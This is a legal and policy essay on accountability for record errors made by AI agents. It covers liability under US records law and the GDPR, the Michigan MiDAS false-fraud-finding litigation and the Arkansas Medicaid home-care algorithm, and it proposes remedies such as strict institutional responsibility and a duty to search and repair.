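Most controls on agents serve the staff member using the agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the people affected also need notice of an action and a way to challenge it. An operator can have a complete technical trace of an action while the person affected has not been told about it, cannot identify it, and has nowhere to complain.

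Shi and DiFranzo checked how well public documents describe these functions, using 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of the 63 sources, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, 37 clearly described its monitoring or activity traces, and 30 clearly recognised effects on third parties. Only two clearly described a way to repair an action's effects. Only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action, and it was general work on contestable AI rather than a description of an agent. One person did most of the coding, and the sample was chosen for its detail, so these numbers suggest what developers think readers want to know about but don't show how common such procedures are inside institutions.

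Unlike most third parties, record subjects can already use the laws described above to dispute what a record contains, but they mostly can't question the agent's action itself. A patient can ask a hospital to remove a false diagnosis, but HIPAA doesn't entitle the patient to learn whether the agent was allowed to open the psychiatric notes, who approved the entry, or whether the same fault has affected other charts. Shi and DiFranzo think an affected person may need to know only what action involved them, under what authority it was taken, which organisation is responsible, and how to seek a correction. Sharing only this exposes less about staff and other patients than sharing a full log.

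Institutions will worry that challenges take clinicians' time away from other patients, since a patient with a grudge could dispute every line of a long chart. European law already lets institutions refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive, and a right to question the agent's action could be limited to entries that can lead to adverse action. With those limits, the case for the right seems strong. An institution already needs an identifier for each such entry if it wants to trace its own mistakes, and printing it on a letter takes little extra work.

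A formal right to correct an entry still leaves the work to the person it describes, who may have little time for it. Someone paid by the hour loses wages to attend a hearing. A parent who reads little English may not recognise the word "amendment" or know that the 90 days have started. Medical notes are difficult even for confident readers, and a patient who doesn't know what nifedipine is won't object to finding it on their medication list. Saucedo could dispute his entry because it was in plain English and described something he remembered.

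Khan and Smith, in the same issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics, suggest a formal process that lets patients flag entries they want a clinician to clarify. A button beside each entry in the portal would be enough, with the same option available by phone in the languages the institution's clients speak. People will also ask AI to read their files, which could help a great deal with the vocabulary. It could also lead to many more requests than records offices handle now, and offices will be tempted to have an agent answer them. An agent could reasonably find the pay stub and show the two figures side by side, but a person who didn't approve the original entry should make the decision.

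## Who answers for the harm

Correcting an entry doesn't compensate the person for losses the error has already caused. Suppose the mother whose two-weekly pay an agent entered as weekly needs three months to get the figure fixed. SNAP rules require the state to restore benefits that a household lost through the agency's error, so she should get back $299 for each month, or $897. But nobody automatically owes her the late fee on her rent, the interest on groceries she bought with a credit card, or the wages she lost by attending a hearing. The agency, the caseworker who approved the entry, the vendor that sells the agent, and the developer of the agent's language model all contributed to the error.

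### What each party owes

The agency owes the most to the person harmed, because the rules on benefits apply whatever tools it uses. It also chose the agent and decided how many entries the caseworker has to approve in an hour.

The caseworker's duty is mainly to the agency that employs her. The agency can discipline her for approving $2,580, but the mother can rarely collect money from her. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work, and many states shield public employees from personal lawsuits over ordinary carelessness. A doctor who signs a note is more exposed to personal liability, because doctors owe a professional duty directly to the patient.

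The vendor owes the agency whatever their contract promises, and the model developer usually has a contract only with the vendor. Neither has a contract with the mother. She could sue them for negligence, but American courts often refuse to award damages for carelessness that caused only financial loss. A patient who didn't get the right drug because of an invented allergy has a better chance, since the harm is physical.

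Contracts also determine who finally pays. Software vendors commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and cap their own liability, often at one year's fees. Suppose a fault in the agent costs 250 households $299 a month for three months, or $224,250 in total. If the agency pays the vendor $100,000 a year and the cap is set at that amount, the agency has to cover the other $124,250, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. The developer's terms may in turn cap what the vendor can recover. A large state can negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to pay claims against the customer, but a village school that accepts standard terms online probably can't.

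The cap doesn't limit what the mother can claim from the agency, since she never agreed to it. The clause about checking can still weaken her case if she sues the vendor, because the vendor will argue that the caseworker's approval was the real cause of the harm.

### How the GDPR divides responsibility

In European law, Article 24 of the GDPR requires the controller, usually the institution (the school, hospital, employer or agency), to take suitable measures to comply and to be able to demonstrate that it has. Under Article 28, the vendor is normally a processor, and the model developer often works for the vendor as a further processor. The vendor needs the institution's authorisation to bring in the developer and must impose the same data protection duties on the developer. If the developer fails in those duties, the vendor remains fully liable to the institution.

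A hospital and a vendor could become joint controllers under Article 26 of the GDPR if, for example, they decided together to use patients' charts to improve the vendor's product. They must then agree who does what, but a patient can exercise GDPR rights against either of them regardless of that agreement.

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss and for other harm, such as distress. A controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage it causes. A processor is liable only if it broke a rule specific to processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible. If both are responsible, the person can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. A patient with €5,000 in losses can therefore claim all of it from the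 hospital, even if the vendor was also responsible.

In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller can't avoid liability just by blaming someone who acted under its authority. A hospital would therefore need a better defence than a nurse's approval of the edit. But the person must show actual damage as well as a breach, though the damage needn't be serious (*UI v Österreichische Post*, C-300/21, 2023). In an EU country, a worried evening like the London patient's might qualify, although the award would probably be small. The hospital could also argue that the error wasn't a breach because it took every reasonable step to keep the chart accurate.

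### Why American records laws rarely pay

FERPA doesn't let a student sue a school. According to Cole, the Department of Education enforces the law and can ultimately withhold federal funds. It is hard to imagine the department using such a drastic sanction over one wrong grade, and withholding funds would also hurt the student who complained.

The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue under FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of student records. A university employee had told the state's teacher certification office about allegations of sexual misconduct against a student who wanted to teach. A jury awarded the student $1,155,000, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation. The Court rejected the FERPA award because Congress had written the law as a set of conditions for funding schools, not as rights for individual students. The remaining damages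 were based on state law, which the ruling did not affect.

HIPAA doesn't let patients sue either, as federal courts have consistently held. The health department can fine a hospital, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents.

A person can sue a federal agency under the Privacy Act, but to get damages for an inaccurate record, they must prove that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. An agency that deploys a poorly tested agent may only have been careless. If it keeps using the agent after employees have complained in writing about wrong ratings, willfulness is much easier to argue.

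Two Supreme Court cases narrowed the damages further. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had disclosed the Social Security number of a man claiming black lung benefits. He was distressed but proved no other loss. The Court held that the act's $1,000 minimum goes only to people who prove actual damages. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), Social Security had given transport officials records that revealed a pilot's HIV status. The Court held that "actual damages" means financial loss, so he couldn't recover for his distress. The dismissed health workers are in a better position because lost pay is a financial loss, but they would have to show that the wrong ratings caused it.

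*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limits who can sue for damages in federal court over an inaccurate record. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It had placed similar alerts in the files of 8,185 people in the class action, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue. No one outside TransUnion had seen the alerts on the other 6,332, and the Supreme Court compared those alerts to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. It ruled 5–4 that these people could not seek damages over their inaccurate files.

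The mother wouldn't face this problem because she lost money. A student might face it if their file contains a false note about plagiarism that no college or employer has seen. The Court also doubted that showing the files to a company's own employees or printing vendors counted as publishing them, and a school could make the same argument about the company that hosts its agent. The ruling leaves some room for people to seek a court-ordered correction before an imminent harm occurs, and state courts can set their own rules on who may sue.

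### The routes that remain

| Route | Whom it can help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Patients injured because a clinician relied on a wrong entry | Proving that a competent clinician would have caught it |
| Negligence | People injured through an institution's or vendor's carelessness | Purely financial losses, and public bodies' immunity |
| Due process | People who lost money or benefits to a public agency | Officials' immunity, and no claim against most private employers or hospitals |
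| State law | People with a claim for defamation or breach of medical confidentiality, for example | Rules differ widely between states |
| Regulators | Anyone, including people with no provable loss | Regulators choose their cases, and fines seldom go to the victim |

These routes can overlap. Some state courts let a patient sue for negligence and use HIPAA's rules as evidence of how a careful hospital would have behaved. In benefit cases, due process has been the most important route, and Michigan's unemployment system shows how long it can take.

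### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The contract to build it was worth more than $47 million, and the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). The system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", in the words of the judge in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. It followed fixed decision trees:

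1. MiDAS compared employers' records with people's claims and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire, often only to an online account, with 10 days to answer (14 on paper).
3. If the person didn't answer in time, it recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person denied giving false information on purpose.
4. It issued notices demanding the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.
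5. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it began collecting the money, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

The system had no means of working out what a person had intended, although intent was what made an overpayment fraud.

Some of the discrepancies came from bad arithmetic. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter and claimed that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work. The system also defaulted to the employer's account when it differed from the worker's. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that Colvin had quit her cleaning job, and in 2014 Colvin got a letter demanding over $13,000. The employer later testified that the report was based on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

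Many people learned they had been accused of fraud only after they lost money. Brian Russell, an electrician, found out after the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. Another electrician, Vela, lost a quarter of his pay every week, according to Michigan Public (2015). The agency had sent his notice to the wrong address two years earlier. Calling for an explanation seldom helped, since about 90% of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered, according to a state audit cited by Undark.

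The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015. It and the US Department of Labor then reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017)). Michigan Advance and others have attributed the 93% figure to the state's auditor general, but the auditor instead reported that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of appeals over misrepresentation, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

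A fuller review followed in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so they might still have owed the benefits but not the penalty that multiplied the debt. The 44% reversal rate is discouraging for anyone who relies on human review. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, but staff who made fraud findings used the same decision trees as the software, so they could easily repeat its mistakes.

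The state also had a financial reason not to examine the fraud accusations closely. A fund that received penalties and interest from the people accused grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)).

### Who paid for MiDAS

To settle an early lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. Two other cases tested who would pay damages.

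In *Cahoo*, the plaintiffs sued individual officials and the companies that had helped with MiDAS. FAST Enterprises, which configured the system, argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project, argued that the agency had made the decisions. CSG had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations, but it had also recommended averaging people's earnings and helped write the tender for a system that would make decisions "without staff intervention".

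In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let the claims against both companies continue. It reasoned that a company can share responsibility for a harm it could foresee, even if the agency had the final say. The court also weighed FAST's contract against it, because the company had promised notices that met legal requirements for delivery. The judge quoted an earlier appeal ruling that "MiDAS did not create itself". The court decided only that a jury could consider whether either company was liable.

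In 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to the last two officials in the case, both supervisors, in the opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. It did so because no earlier case had clearly established that their forms and notices were unconstitutional for people whose benefits had already ended and who could appeal before losing money. By then the trial judge had refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class, so the case covered only four people. The claims against the two companies were still pending.

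The other case, *Bauserman*, was against the agency itself. Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months when the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund. In September 2015 he sued on behalf of himself and others. The agency later declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

The Michigan Supreme Court did not establish that such a lawsuit could win damages until 2022. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, four of the seven justices held that people can seek damages from the state for violating their rights under its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or an adequate remedy already exists. They also held that the state can be liable for its agents' conduct even when no official policy required it. "Agents" here means human officials, but the principle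 would make it harder for an agency to deny responsibility for a caseworker who approved a wrong entry. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature should create such a right to damages. The third would have kept the older test that Michigan's appeals court had used, and would have denied damages in this case under that test.

That victory doesn't automatically help people elsewhere. The Michigan court cited a description of other state courts as almost evenly divided on the issue. Weeks earlier, in *Egbert v. Boule*, the US Supreme Court had almost eliminated comparable claims under the federal constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

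Michigan agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). More than 3,000 people shared the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a page by their law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. That averages less than $6,700 each, before any legal fees. The agency had charged more than 40,000 people. Many were too late to join the lawsuit because a 2019 ruling in the same case had applied a six-month deadline that started when the state first took their money.

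The agency separately refunded about $21 million, but the money couldn't undo all the harm. More than 1,000 people had filed for bankruptcy. Colvin had trained in criminal justice, and a sheriff's office refused to hire her because of the fraud charge. A judge dismissed the charge in early 2020, nearly six years after the letter.

### The Arkansas home care cuts

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid could get. Thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state, told Axios that officials hadn't projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half after the state began using the algorithm, nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked, so De Liban figured it out himself.

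The state courts stopped the system mainly because Arkansas hadn't given the public proper notice before adopting it. That ruling helped everyone affected without requiring each person to prove an error in their own case. But an order to stop using a system doesn't compensate people for the months they went without help getting out of bed.

### What carries over to AI agents

The defences will be familiar. An agency will say it relied on experts, a vendor will say it followed instructions, and a supervisor will say no earlier case dealt with this technology. Notices will still go to old addresses, and one fault can harm thousands of people before any of them reaches a lawyer.

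Fault may be harder to prove with an agent. Anyone who saw Grifka's figures could divide by 13 and find the mistake, and the same inputs would always produce the same result. An agent might read a pay stub correctly today and wrongly tomorrow, and the cause could be the model, the vendor's instructions to it or a blurred scan. Without logs from the time, a court may never learn which. Such scattered errors also make a class action difficult, because each person's case depends on different facts. If an agent misreads every pay stub from one employer, the affected households have a much clearer common claim.

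Under due process law, courts treat a loss caused by an established government procedure more strictly than one caused by an employee's random, unauthorised act. For a random act, a remedy afterwards may be enough, and mere negligence doesn't violate the federal due process clause. MiDAS was plainly a procedure, since the agency had approved a rule that treated silence as fraud. An agency could describe an AI agent's misreading as a random slip, like a clerk's typing error. The household should answer that letting the agent change incomes without an effective check was a procedure, even if the particular slip was random. That seems the better view, particularly if the agency had measured the error rate and knew roughly how many households the errors would harm.

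Vendors of AI agents will find it harder to blame a misread date on their customer's policy. The agency gave FAST the rules to program, but a customer who buys an agent doesn't decide how the model reads documents.

### Four proposals

**Strict institutional responsibility** would make the institution pay for harm from a wrong entry without the person having to prove who was at fault. Michele Gilman, the law professor who questioned Michigan's new case reader, told Michigan Advance that an agency can't be allowed to say "our vendor screwed up". The institution benefits from the time saved, so it should also pay for the errors. Suppose an agent saves three minutes on each of 200,000 edits a year. At $40 an hour, that is worth $400,000. If 200 wrong entries get past staff and each costs a household $900, full compensation would take $180,000 of those savings. An agency that couldn't afford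 this would be saving money only because households were covering the losses.

Critics can fairly object that a public agency pays damages from the same budget that pays for caseworkers, so other poor households might bear the cost. If the rule applied only to AI agents, it could also push agencies back to using less accurate clerks. The rule should therefore apply to every entry, whoever made it, and limit damages to proven losses plus a modest fixed sum for distress.

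**Vendor liability** puts the cost on the company that can fix a fault for all its customers at once. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves partly in this direction by treating software as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injuries and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. A patient harmed because an agent added a made-up allergy to their record might be able to claim under it, but a mother who lost food benefits could not.

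However, a vendor doesn't control how an agency uses its agent. The agency decides whether the agent can edit incomes and whether staff have 30 seconds or five minutes to check. If the vendor always paid, the agency would have less reason to check. A narrower rule would hold vendors liable for faults they knew about, or should have found by reasonable testing, and stop them from capping that liability by contract.

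Mandatory incident reporting could help a hospital prevent its agent from repeating a mistake made by another hospital's agent, but it wouldn't compensate anyone. Under the EU's AI Act, vendors of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A wrong entry that causes serious harm to health could qualify, but most AI medical scribes aren't classified as high-risk.

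Reporting requirements can penalize the institutions that check their records most carefully. A hospital that checks 2,000 entries and finds ten errors has ten to report, while another hospital that checks nothing has none and looks safer. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring institutions to report how many entries they checked, and by not using a prompt report as grounds for a fine, but they would still miss errors that nobody noticed.

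**A duty to search and repair** would help people who don't know that an agent harmed them. An institution that discovered a fault would have to find the other entries it affected, correct them, restore what people lost and alert anyone who received the wrong data. Finding those entries is feasible if provenance records identify the agent's version. Michigan did a version of this when it reviewed 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. Few of those people would have had a lawyer, so the review probably helped most of them more than any lawsuit.

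It is hard to decide when a model is faulty, because every model makes some mistakes. If a single wrong entry triggered a search of all 200,000 edits, the agency would have little time for other work. A workable trigger would be an error with an identifiable cause that other entries could share, such as one employer's pay stub layout or one update to the model. The search would then cover 250 households, or perhaps 2,000. Scattered errors would not trigger a search, and the people they harm would still depend on notices and corrections.

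Michigan's experience also suggests that the duty should include a deadline and an immediate stop to collection. After switching off automatic findings, the agency took two years to finish its review. It mailed one woman, Kristen Mendyk, a new decision in October 2016, and the letter came back undeliverable. In March 2020 the director of a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that the clinic believed the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged.
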